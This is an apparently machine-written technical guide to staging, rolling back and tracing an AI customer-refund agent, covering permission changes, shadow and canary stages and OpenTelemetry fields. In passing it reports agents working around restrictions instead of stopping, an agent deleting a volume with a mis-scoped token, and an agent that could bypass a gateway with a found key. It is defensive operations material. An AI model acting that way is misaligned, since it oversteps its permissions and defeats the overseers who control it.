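| Change | Stage for re-entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New model version chosen by the shop | CI | Any decision may change, including those the agent used to get right |
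| Model changed by the provider | CI, with canary limits on the live agent meanwhile | The changed agent is already handling customers |
| Prompt | CI | An edit can alter behaviour it was not meant to affect |
| Tool definition | CI | The model chooses tools by their descriptions, and the fake store and recorder need the same change |
| Wider permission on an existing tool | Shadow | The tests still hold, but nobody has seen enough decisions on the newly permitted cases |
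| Narrower permission | CI, unless the cut is urgent | The agent can do less, but it may respond badly to refusals |
| New connected data source | Shadow, after a brief CI check of the connection | Test data can't show everything the live source contains |
| Edit to an existing source, such as the returns policy | CI | The team can rerun the same complaints and see which decisions changed |

The **provider may change the model** before the shop can test the new one. If the provider offers a fixed version, the shop should specify that version in its settings and move to a newer one only after testing. Otherwise, it should run a small set of test complaints every day, so that a sudden change in the results reveals the new model. It can then lower the refund cap to £50 and send most requests to staff or an earlier agent while the new model goes through CI and shadow.

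Prompt edits can change an agent's behavior even when the code stays the same. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* lists treating them as low-risk among common mistakes. Changes to tool descriptions can have similar effects. The six agencies warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so rewording the refund tool's description could lead to more refunds.

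Losing a data source can change how an agent behaves. *AURA* (Kim, Narain and Nemirovsky, 2026) describes agents at Disney that look for failures in the recommendations of two streaming services and sort viewing sessions into categories of failure. When a wipe left one service's category database empty, the agents put every session into just two categories until engineers restored the list. The team also retests its prompts against historical results before upgrading a model.

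Any change to permissions is a separate release, as raising the canary's refund cap is. AWS recommends keeping tool permissions under version control along with prompts, and giving each version a number, a description, an author and a link to its test results. If the shop raises the cap from £500 to £600, it should also write stopping rules and record the old value.

Permissions sometimes change without anyone intending a release. The payment provider may add an operation to an existing key, or an administrator may put the agent's account in a group with wider rights. The shop can catch these changes by regularly comparing each credential's actual permissions with the recorded version.

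### Trying out a permission policy in shadow

Teams can also run a permission policy in shadow, recording its decisions without enforcing them. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a service that checks tool calls at a gateway, outside the agent's code. In log-only mode, the service records whether it would have allowed or denied each call.

A team can apply log-only mode to one new rule or to the whole policy engine. With a live agent, the team should normally apply it only to the new rule, because AWS warns that putting the engine in log-only mode stops enforcement of every rule in it. A shop that put the whole engine in this mode to test one new limit would also stop enforcing its £500 cap.

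Suppose the shop is considering a rule that refuses refunds to anyone who has had three in the past month. In a week of log-only running, the rule would have refused 140 refunds, and staff find that 120 of them were legitimate. The shop has learned, without turning away any customers, that the rule is too strict. But because log-only running blocks nothing, the shop has also paid the 20 wrongful refunds, so this method doesn't suit an emergency.

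As in a shadow run of an agent, the log is less reliable after the first call that the rule would have refused, because after a real refusal the agent might have offered a replacement kettle or tried a smaller amount.

Teams can also test a draft rule on old records. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that a checker with fixed rules made identical decisions on 2,975 tool calls from 1,134 recorded runs, whether it checked them afterwards or in a simulation of live use. Fixed rules would be expected to give the same decisions when given the same information, so the shop has to save that information, such as how many refunds the customer had received at the time.

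*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan et al., 2026) reports that PayPal first runs new spending limits on language models in shadow mode. Its gateway serves more than 12,000 developers, and a faulty limit could otherwise cut off AI tools for the whole company. The gateway controls access to models, while a companion system controls tools.

Loosening a policy is riskier than tightening one, because a log can show which extra calls a looser rule would allow but not what would happen if they went through. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a cautious intermediate step. Agent libOS is software that sits between an agent and the files, services and other resources it uses. It includes an optional classifier that assesses requests for approval and is off by default. In shadow mode, the software records what it would have decided with the classifier's help, but its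 actual decisions stay the same.

Only a separate canary path can grant permission, and each grant lets the agent perform one exact operation, once, within a short time. The agent can't pass the grant to another agent. The operation must be on a fixed list of low-risk reads and diffs (comparisons between versions of a file), and the request must already have passed every other check. The classifier can only block a grant or send the request to a person, so an attacker who fools it gains at most a low-risk operation that the fixed rules already allow.

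The shop could use a similar path to let the agent read an order's delivery history once without asking staff. A £600 refund would not qualify. Zhang reports no unauthorised effects in 33 scripted tasks, but these test whether the software enforces its rules and are weak evidence of how well the classifier would judge live requests.

### Withdrawing a permission or rolling back the agent

Withdrawing a permission stops the agent from doing one thing but leaves the current version running, whereas rollback replaces the whole version. If wrongful refunds rise, the shop can set the refund cap to zero. The agent can still read orders and prepare cases while staff make the payments.

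Withdrawing a permission can also be faster than rolling back the agent. The AgentCore service lets security staff change what an agent may do without modifying its code, whereas a rollback may involve prompts, tools, memory and open sessions. AWS's target for restoring an earlier version is under five minutes, and the shop receives about 70 requests in five minutes.

Withdrawing a permission works well when the team knows which action is causing harm but not yet why. It may be the only remedy if fraudsters have found wording that also tricks every earlier version of the agent. But if the agent is misreading orders, it will still send wrong emails and make wrong edits after it loses permission to issue refunds, so the shop should roll it back to an earlier version.

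Removing one permission can cause other problems. The agent might keep sending emails that promise refunds it can no longer pay, so the shop should hold those emails for approval. The agent might also look for another way to finish its task, as the PocketOS agent did when a credential failed.

The withdrawal has to apply to refunds that are approved but unpaid, credentials that are still valid, and any stored decisions. The team should then try a refund that the new rule should block. PayPal's gateway keeps the last good set of rules if an update fails to load. This is sensible in most cases, but if the failed update was a withdrawal, the old permission would remain in force.

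A later rollback can also restore a permission that the shop has withdrawn. AWS recommends returning to a version that the team has designated as known-good, rather than simply the previous one, and treats tool permissions as part of that version. If the known-good version dates from before the withdrawal, the £500 refunds come back with it. Agent libOS avoids this by restoring only those rights that current rules still allow:

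rights after rollback = rights in the old version ∩ rights allowed now

The symbol ∩ means that a right must be in both sets.

AWS advises teams to rehearse rollback every quarter, and the shop should rehearse withdrawing permissions at the same time. The six agencies recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. In a July follow-up, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also called for ways to interrupt or halt agents. Software can withdraw the permission, since a false alarm would only delay some refunds, but a person should decide when to restore it. Staff also need enough spare time to handle refunds while the permission is withdrawn, because someone may trigger the alarm on purpose.

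### OpenAI's pause and partial restoration

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company withdrew access to an internal model built to work alone for long periods. During limited use by OpenAI staff, the model sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping, a behaviour that pre-deployment tests had not revealed. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually but led to an outcome that nobody would have approved.

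OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session for the user to examine. It then reran some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

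The case supports limited release, because staff found the problems before many people had access. But OpenAI does not say what share of problems staff caught, judged their severity itself, and acknowledges that the reruns did not always reproduce the original behaviour. It disclosed the breach of Hugging Face in the same month, so a few weeks without incident in one internal setting did not guarantee safety in others.

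Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in August OpenAI restored a more limited way to run code and assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. The company also reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that remain in place between tasks.

### How the guidance compares

The six agencies, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published their guidance on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). They recommend deploying agents in phases, with gradually increasing access and autonomy, and evaluating them continuously to decide when to expand an agent's scope or reduce it after failures. They give no threshold for either decision and cite no trial showing that phased deployment reduces harm. Their examples are invented, and they acknowledge that current evaluation methods can miss critical problems.

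They also say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. On a strict reading, that rules out an agent that pays £500 refunds on its own, however well it performed in the canary stage.

AWS is more specific. Besides the five-minute target and quarterly rehearsals, it suggests starting new behaviour at 5 to 10 per cent of traffic, but it offers no evidence for any of these numbers. Five minutes may be quick enough for a shop but much too slow for an agent that trades shares. AWS also sells the services it recommends. Its lens contains 150 practices, with the risk of neglecting them rated high for 90, medium for 59 and low for one, so the ratings are little help to a team that can adopt only ten.

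Kim and colleagues describe tighter permissions than either set of guidance requires. Disney's agents can read production data but not change it. They write code changes in an isolated copy of the repository, and a named engineer owns every change that ships. Engineers can reject a finding, and they receive the session records behind it so they can check it. The agents therefore only propose changes, and the report describes no plan to give them write access to production data.

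Some evidence suggests that these checks matter. In one early run, an agent invented 904 session identifiers, and software now removes such identifiers. Engineers also ran offline tests of two plausible fixes for the most common problem, and neither improved recommendations for the affected sessions. However, Kim and colleagues do not compare their arrangement with a less restricted one, so its benefits could come more from the automatic checks than from the named owner.

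### When staging costs too much

For some agents, all five stages would cost more than they save. Suppose a shop's internal agent suggests tags for 200 product photographs a day, gets 5 per cent wrong, and each mistake costs £1 to correct. The expected loss is £10 a day. If a shadow recorder, a canary and the staff time to run them cost £10,000 and halved the errors, the shop would save £5 a day and need 2,000 days to recover the money. The extra stages also delay improvements, so customers and staff use the worse version for longer.

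A team could reasonably take such an agent from CI straight to production, provided it has an off switch and can change only the tags. If someone later lets the agent edit prices, the £1 estimate no longer applies, and the agent should go through the shadow and canary stages. A read-only agent is not low-risk either if it could leak private data.

Cheaper review would weaken the cost argument. Disney spent about $321 to have a language model judge 96,801 sessions, or a third of a cent each. At that rate, judging all 20,000 of the shop's daily sessions would cost about $66 a day, whereas staff would need 333 hours. But the judge's accuracy is uncertain. A panel of three other models agreed with 96 per cent of a sample of its verdicts on one service and 88 per cent on the other, and people have yet to check the verdicts independently. The shop could use such a judge to choose which sessions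 staff read, but shouldn't yet let it decide alone when to raise a refund cap.

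## Recording the stage in traces

A customer tells a shop that her £40 refund never arrived. A clerk searches the agent's records and finds the line "refund issued, £40, success". The payment provider may have sent the money, or the line may come from a shadow run, in which the recorder returned a fake success response and sent nothing. Unless the record shows which happened, the clerk has to guess, and the shop may pay the customer twice or not at all.

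### One refund run as a trace

A trace records one agent run as a set of spans. Each span records one step, with its start time, duration and a set of named fields. All the spans in a run share a trace identifier, and each span except the first also includes the identifier of its parent span, so software can display the run as a tree. The kettle refund produces eight spans.

| Span | Belongs to | Step |
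|---|---|---|
| 1. `invoke_agent refund-agent` | None | The whole run |
| 2. `chat` | 1 | The model requests the order |
| 3. `execute_tool read_order` | 1 | The application looks up the order |
| 4. `chat` | 1 | The model requests a £40 refund |
| 5. `execute_tool issue_refund` | 1 | The application handles the refund request |
| 6. `chat` | 1 | The model requests an email |
| 7. `execute_tool send_email` | 1 | The application handles the email request |
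| 8. `chat` | 1 | The model writes its final reply |

The span names follow conventions from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines a common trace format that different products can read. *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, published by Greptime, which sells a database for traces, gives a similar tree for a research agent.

The clerk needs span 5, which records the refund tool call. Its name starts with "execute_tool", and it shows the same amount and result in a canary run, where the provider pays the customer, as in a shadow run, where the customer isn't paid. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of fields for AI systems, defines the result field as what the tool returned "if any and if execution was successful". If the shop puts the recorder's invented reply in that field in a shadow run, anyone who knows the definition will take it as evidence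 that the refund went through.

### The current OpenTelemetry fields

| What the field records | OpenTelemetry name | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | `deployment.environment.name` | Stable |
| Program and its version | `service.name`, `service.version` | Stable |
| Agent and its version | `gen_ai.agent.name`, `gen_ai.agent.version` | Development |
| Conversation with the customer | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | Development |
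| Model requested, and model that answered | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` | Development |
| Tool, and the individual call | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | Development |
| Input and output of the call | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Development |

An application may request a model by its general name and get an answer from a particular dated version. The trace's two model fields record both, so they can show when the provider changes the version. The developer supplies the agent's version, which should identify the whole configuration.

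"Development" means that names and structures may still change. In spring 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which covers model calls, both had this status. The project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June, and its notice *Moved* states that it no longer maintains the old pages. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that on 21 August the new repository still had the "Development" label and no official release.

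The official list has no field for a tool's status, although one would be useful to the shop. Business Tech Navigator describes a release with settled fields, including one for tool status, but Wang's differing account is more credible because it is based on a dated check of the repository.

The unsettled names already cause problems. Programs that write spans keep using the older names until someone changes a setting, so two of the shop's services may label the same thing differently. For example, `gen_ai.provider.name` replaced `gen_ai.system`, and a search for one misses spans that use the other. Wang recommends treating the set of fields a team emits as a versioned interface and testing it.

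### Why the environment field is not enough

OpenTelemetry's *Deployment* lists four values for the environment: development, test, staging and production. A team must use one of these if it applies, and may invent its own only if none does. Shadow, canary and full production share an environment, so traces from all three carry the value "production". The service name doesn't distinguish them either, because a service keeps the same identity in every environment.

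A team that runs its shadow candidate in a separate account could argue that the account is a separate environment and label it "shadow". That would keep shadow refunds out of searches for "production", but canary and full production would still share a label. The label also wouldn't distinguish live actions from previews within the same run, and GitHub's staged mode allows runs that mix the two.

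A few other standard fields come close to recording the stage. OpenTelemetry's *User agent* includes one that marks a request as coming from a bot or a test. This suits CI and the automatic checks that many companies run against their live sites, but not shadow, where a real customer wrote the request and only the effect is artificial. OpenTelemetry's field for deployment status records whether a rollout failed or succeeded, which has no bearing on a refund. The field for errors could record a blocked call, but a refund that the provider declined would look much the same.

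OpenTelemetry's lists of fields for deployments, user agents, agents and tools have no field for whether a call was executed, simulated, blocked or held for approval. The new repository may add one, so a team should check there before creating its own. The team can prefix the names of its own fields, as in `shop.effect_status`, to avoid a clash with later official names.

### A minimal record

The shop can add eight items to the span of every tool call that would change something.

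| Item | Example | What it tells the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Shadow | Which permissions should have applied |
| Version and rollout group | Version 43, candidate | Which configuration acted, and on which side of the comparison |
| Effect status | Simulated | Whether anything real changed |
| Executor | Recorder | Which system answered the call |
| Credential identifier | shadow-read-4 | Whose authority the call used |
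| Permission decision and policy version | Allowed, policy 12 | Which rule let the call through |
| Approval | Not required | Whether a person agreed, who, and when |
| Linked run | The incumbent's trace | What the incumbent did with the same request |

Effect status has four main values. "Executed" means a live system made the change, and "simulated" means a stand-in handled the call and no customer's money, messages or records changed. "Blocked" means software rejected the call, and "held" means the call is waiting for approval. A refund written to a test ledger in CI counts as simulated, even though it changes the test database. Otherwise, anyone totaling executed refunds would have to remember to exclude the tests.

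Traces have to record the effect status separately from the stage, because the stage doesn't reliably show whether an effect was real. Anthropic's misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations were tests, but six of the runs reached real companies' systems. Inferring the status from the stage would have labeled those break-ins as simulated. The status also has to be recorded for each call instead of the whole run, because one run can include both a live comment and a previewed code change.

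Traces need to record the rollout group because two copies of the agent can have the same version number. For example, when the shop runs a second copy of the incumbent in shadow to measure how often the two disagree by chance, only the production copy pays refunds.

The shop can check the stage label against the executor and the credential. If a span labelled "shadow" has the live payment provider as its executor, the boundary has failed, and software can raise an alarm. The trace should contain only the credential's name, never the secret itself. At PocketOS, the token's name would have shown at once that the agent had deleted a storage volume with a token made for managing web domains.

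Recording the policy version lets the shop reconstruct a decision after the limits have changed. For example, a £550 refund paid without approval violates a £500 cap but not a £600 one. If a new rule runs in log-only mode, the span should record both the rule's result and whether the software enforced it. Otherwise the trace may show a refund as refused when the customer received it.

Each approval needs its own identifier as well as the clerk's name, so that the shop can count the refunds it produced. The record should also include the amount the clerk saw. If she approved £60 and the agent paid £600, the fault is in the software, not her judgement.

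The link to the incumbent's run lets a reviewer open both decisions side by side. The application's request number for each complaint could also connect the runs, but a direct link between the two traces is safer because the same customer may write twice about one kettle and a worker may retry a failed run.

Qi and colleagues give the closest published equivalent, a minimum list for agent traces in six groups.

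| Their group | What it contains | What the minimal record adds |
|---|---|---|
| Context identifiers | Episode, and an anonymised user or session | Stage, rollout group, linked run |
| Version pins | Model, prompt, tool wrappers, policy | Nothing |
| Agent internals | Plan summary, selected tools, confidence | Nothing |
| Tool evidence | Calls, arguments, permission checks, outputs, errors | Effect status, executor, credential identifier |
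| Safety and security checks | Policy decisions, redactions, violations | Whether the software enforced each decision |
| Oversight events | Alerts, approvals, takeovers | The amount approved, and a count of its uses |

Their list doesn't include the deployment stage or what happened to a call. Recording "outputs" wouldn't distinguish an invented success from a real one. Elsewhere they recommend that traces include outcomes and the environment version, but that version identifies a software setup, which shadow and canary can share.

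In other respects their list is fuller. A shop that adopted only the eight items would not record when a staff member takes over a session, which is one of the best signs that an agent is struggling. The plan summary is less useful for deciding whether money moved. Qi and colleagues themselves want important compliance claims to be verifiable from logged evidence instead of the agent's free-form explanations.

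### The same refund in all five stages

The table gives span 5 of the kettle run as each stage should record it. The identifiers are invented.

| Field | Local | CI | Shadow | Canary | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Refund £40 | Refund £40 | Refund £40 | Refund £40 | Refund £40 |
| Result given to the model | Success | Success | Success | Success | Success |
| Environment | development | test | production | production | production |
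| Stage | local | ci | shadow | canary | production |
| Agent version | 43 | 43 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| Rollout group | None | None | Candidate, on a copied request | Candidate, 5 per cent | All customers |
| Effect status | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Executed | Executed |
| Executor | Fake store on the laptop | Simulator on the test machine | Recorder | Payment provider | Payment provider |
| Credential | None | ci-test-12 | shadow-read-4, no payment rights | canary-refund-3 | live-refund-9 |
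| Permission decision | Allowed, test policy | Allowed, test policy | Allowed, canary policy 12 | Allowed, canary policy 12 | Allowed, production policy 15 |
| Approval | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Linked run | None | Test case 118 | Incumbent's run | None | None |
| Provider's refund number | None | None | None | R-70412 | R-88156 |

The top two rows, which are roughly what an ordinary log would contain, are the same for every stage. The environment row separates local and CI from the other three stages but doesn't distinguish those three from one another. The shadow column lists the canary's policy because the recorder applies the canary's limits.

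Larger refunds would use the other two values. In canary, the software blocks a £60 refund and passes the case to the incumbent. In production, it holds a £600 refund for a clerk. After she approves it and the provider pays, the software should add a second entry marked "executed" and keep the first, so that the trace still shows how long the customer waited.

### Who writes the labels, and how they travel

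The infrastructure should write the stage label, because the agent may be wrong about where it is running, and a coding agent with a shell might change the variable that holds the label. The platform that starts the program already knows the stage and can include it in the program's signed identity. The collector, the service that receives the spans, can then set the label from that identity and overwrite any label the program sent. The trace can hold the label whether or not the agent is told its stage.

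The component that handled the call must record the effect status. The recorder writes "simulated", the permission check writes "blocked" or "held", and the software that contacts the payment provider writes "executed". The agent's final reply can't replace this record, because the model only repeats the result it received.

Spans from one run often come from several programs. A refund might pass from the agent's application to the order service, then to a payment service and an accounts system. Each has to receive the trace identifier with the request, or its spans will form a separate trace. Greptime describes this problem with MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common way to connect agents to tools that other programs run. Without the identifier, the agent and the tool's server produce two unconnected traces. OpenTelemetry's conventions for MCP have the agent's side pass the identifier to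 the server, so that the server's span appears under the agent's.

The stage label can travel the same way. OpenTelemetry calls such extra values "baggage", and programs usually send them in request headers. A receiving service doesn't automatically copy baggage into its own spans, so each service needs a line of code to do so. The label is most often lost in jobs that run later. If the accounts system collects the day's refunds from a table at midnight, it no longer has the request headers, so the table itself must include the stage and effect status.

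A header is also easy to forge or lose, so a service should use the credential, not a "canary" label in the header, to decide whether to pay a refund. If a request to change something has no stage label, the safest response is to refuse it. Reports should list unlabelled refunds separately instead of assuming they were real. The shop should strip its labels from requests to outside companies, which don't need to know about its trials.

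Connecting the spans creates a risk of double counting. When an agent calls a tool through MCP, the agent and the server each write a span for the same call. If a report adds up the amounts in all refund spans, a £40 refund is counted as £80. The shop should count distinct actions, using the idempotency key or the tool call ID.

### A request is not a confirmation

Even an "executed" status recorded in good faith can be premature. When the application sends a refund to the payment provider, the provider may accept it and pay, or accept it but fail to pay two days later because the customer has closed her account. If the connection drops before the provider answers, the application can't tell whether the provider paid.

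The shop therefore needs a temporary fifth value, "unconfirmed", for a call it has sent but whose outcome it doesn't know. It should change the value to "executed" only when the provider returns a refund number, and should record any later failure in another entry. Emails need similar care, because a mail service may accept a message and still fail to deliver it.

The best check on the traces is the provider's list of refunds, which neither the agent nor the shop's tracing software writes. Suppose the traces for one canary day contain 610 executed refunds and three unconfirmed ones, and the provider lists 612 under the canary's credential. After matching them by refund number and idempotency key, the shop finds that two of the unconfirmed refunds went through, and it can pay the third. The provider should list no refunds under a shadow credential. Even one would mean that the block on actions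 had failed, whatever the traces contain.

This comparison also reveals actions missing from the traces. Wang, whose employer TrueFoundry sells a gateway for AI traffic, points out that a gateway records only the calls that pass through it. An agent that found a payment key in a file and used it from a shell would bypass the gateway and produce no refund span.

### How simulated results contaminate other data

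The most obvious risk of a shadow refund is an error in the shop's accounts. At the canary's average of £20 per session, the shop refunds about £400,000 a day across 20,000 requests. If a shadow run also handles all those requests, a dashboard that adds up every refund span from the production environment will show about £800,000, although the shop paid only half of that.

Automatic limits can make the mistake more serious. If the counter for the canary's £25,000 daily ceiling includes shadow refunds, it reaches the ceiling in about 90 minutes, and real customers in the canary stop receiving refunds. The counter should include executed refunds and held or unconfirmed ones that may still become real, but never simulated ones.

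Memory is harder to clean. A shadow candidate might save a note that the customer received £40 for her kettle. If the live agent uses the same memory, it could read the note a week later and refuse a valid claim. The shop can prevent this by giving shadow runs a separate memory. It should also store the trace identifier with every note, so that if a note still reaches the live agent, staff can find everything else from the same run. Qi and colleagues recommend quarantining contaminated memory entries during incident handling.

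They also recommend building new tests from shadow-run traces, because these reflect real requests. This is good advice for the requests, but the tool results are less reliable once the recorder has answered a call. A model trained on such traces could learn that refunds always succeed, or learn to request a second one when the first doesn't appear. For training and tests, the shop should keep each shadow run only up to its first simulated result, or replace the later results with realistic ones.

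Combining stages distorts success rates in a similar way. Suppose the candidate handles 1,000 requests a day as a canary and shadows the incumbent on the other 19,000. In shadow, 99 per cent of its runs end in apparent success, because the recorder rarely declines anything, while in canary 94 per cent succeed. A dashboard that combines both stages shows 98.75 per cent. If the canary's success rate then drops to 80 per cent, the combined figure falls only to 98.05 per cent, and the team may dismiss the change as noise.

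Test runs can have the same effect. If the shop sends an easy test complaint through the live system every minute, it adds 1,440 successes a day, more than all the canary's sessions. These runs have "production" as their environment, so the shop should mark them with OpenTelemetry's field for synthetic traffic and leave them out of the rate.

### Sampling

Companies often keep only a fraction of their traces to save money. If they sample at random when a run starts, they choose whether to keep its trace before they can see what happens in the run. If one run in 1,000 contains a blocked call, the shop has about 20 such runs a day. Keeping a random 1 per cent of traces would miss all of them on about 82 per cent of days (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82).

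OpenTelemetry recommends setting the operation, provider, model, and server address and port when a span begins, so that early sampling decisions can use them. The shop can add the stage, which it knows at the start, and use it to keep every canary trace. The effect status doesn't exist yet, so the shop can't use it for these decisions.

The alternative is to wait until the run ends before deciding whether to keep a trace. The software can then keep every trace that contains a blocked, held or unconfirmed call, but it has to store all the spans until then. This takes little storage for a refund that finishes in minutes and much more for a coding agent that works all day.

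Keeping traces selectively also distorts any rate the team calculates from them. If the shop keeps traces of all 20 runs with a blocked call and 1 per cent of the other 19,980, it has about 220 traces, and 9 per cent of them contain a blocked call, compared with a true rate of 0.1 per cent. Each trace should therefore record its probability of being kept, so that the team can count an ordinary trace as 100 runs and one with a blocked call as a single run.

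Comparing the candidate with the incumbent requires both agents' traces of the same request. The shop can choose which traces to keep by hashing the request number they share, so that both are kept or dropped together. At a 10 per cent sampling rate, this gives it 1,900 complete pairs out of 19,000 a day. Sampling each agent's traces independently at the same rate would keep only 1 per cent of the pairs, or 190.

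The minimal record takes up about a kilobyte per call. At three calls per request, that adds up to 60 megabytes a day, or 22 gigabytes a year, so the shop can keep every record and sample only the full traces, which include long messages.

### Private data and access

Messages are the most useful part of a trace for finding a fault, and the most sensitive. OpenTelemetry warns that the message fields are likely to contain personal data, and makes them opt-in. Greptime describes three options: recording no content, which is the default; recording it on the span; and storing it elsewhere with only a reference on the span. Anyone with access to the traces can read content recorded on the span, while a separate store can have its own access rules and deletion date.

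Greptime says instrumentation should likewise record a tool's input only where privacy policies permit. For the refund agent, that input includes the order number and amount, so the default trace, which has no content, shows that the agent called the refund tool but not the amount it requested. The shop should copy those two values into the minimal record and leave the complaint, the address and the email text in the separate store.

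Qi and colleagues recommend collecting no more than necessary, limiting how long rationales and tool traces are kept, and removing secrets from logs. They acknowledge that engineers may not find the cause of a fault in a redacted trace, so they suggest tiered access. At the shop, most staff could see totals, engineers could see the minimal record, and a few people could open the full messages, with each opening logged.

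The shop should keep data from shadow runs for the shortest time, because these runs duplicate customers' data without serving the customers. It might delete the messages from a shadow run after 30 days, by which time staff should have reviewed the disagreements, and keep messages from live refunds until customers can no longer dispute the refunds. If a customer asks for a copy of her data or for its deletion, the shop has to search the shadow store too.

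### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act requires automatic logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness and, according to Qi and colleagues, many components of self-driving cars. Companies must keep the logs for at least six months. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

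An agent that refunds kettles probably falls outside the high-risk class, but older laws still apply to it. Accounting rules typically require a business to keep payment records for years, while data-protection law forbids it to keep personal data longer than it needs. Storing the minimal record separately from the messages helps with both, since the shop can delete the complaint and still keep the amount and the refund number.

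### Tamper evidence

A record that someone can quietly edit is weak evidence in a dispute. Even if the agent can't change its own logs, an administrator or an intruder might. A common protection is to store with each entry a hash that depends on the entry and on the previous hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Here H is a hash function, and hₙ is the hash stored with entry n. If someone changes the amount in entry 500 from £400 to £40, the entry's hash no longer matches. To hide the change, the intruder would have to recalculate that hash and every later one. To detect this, the shop can send the latest hash every hour to an account that its administrators can't alter. A rewritten chain would then not match the stored copy, and neither would a chain with the last day's entries removed.

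Deleting the customer's complaint breaks the chain if the complaint is part of an entry. The entry should instead contain a hash of the complaint combined with a random value, and both the complaint and the random value should stay in the separate store. After the shop deletes both, the chain still matches, and nobody can recover the complaint by hashing guesses at its wording.

A matching chain shows only that nobody has changed the entries since the software wrote them. If a faulty recorder labelled a real refund "simulated", the chain would still match, and only the provider's list would reveal the error.
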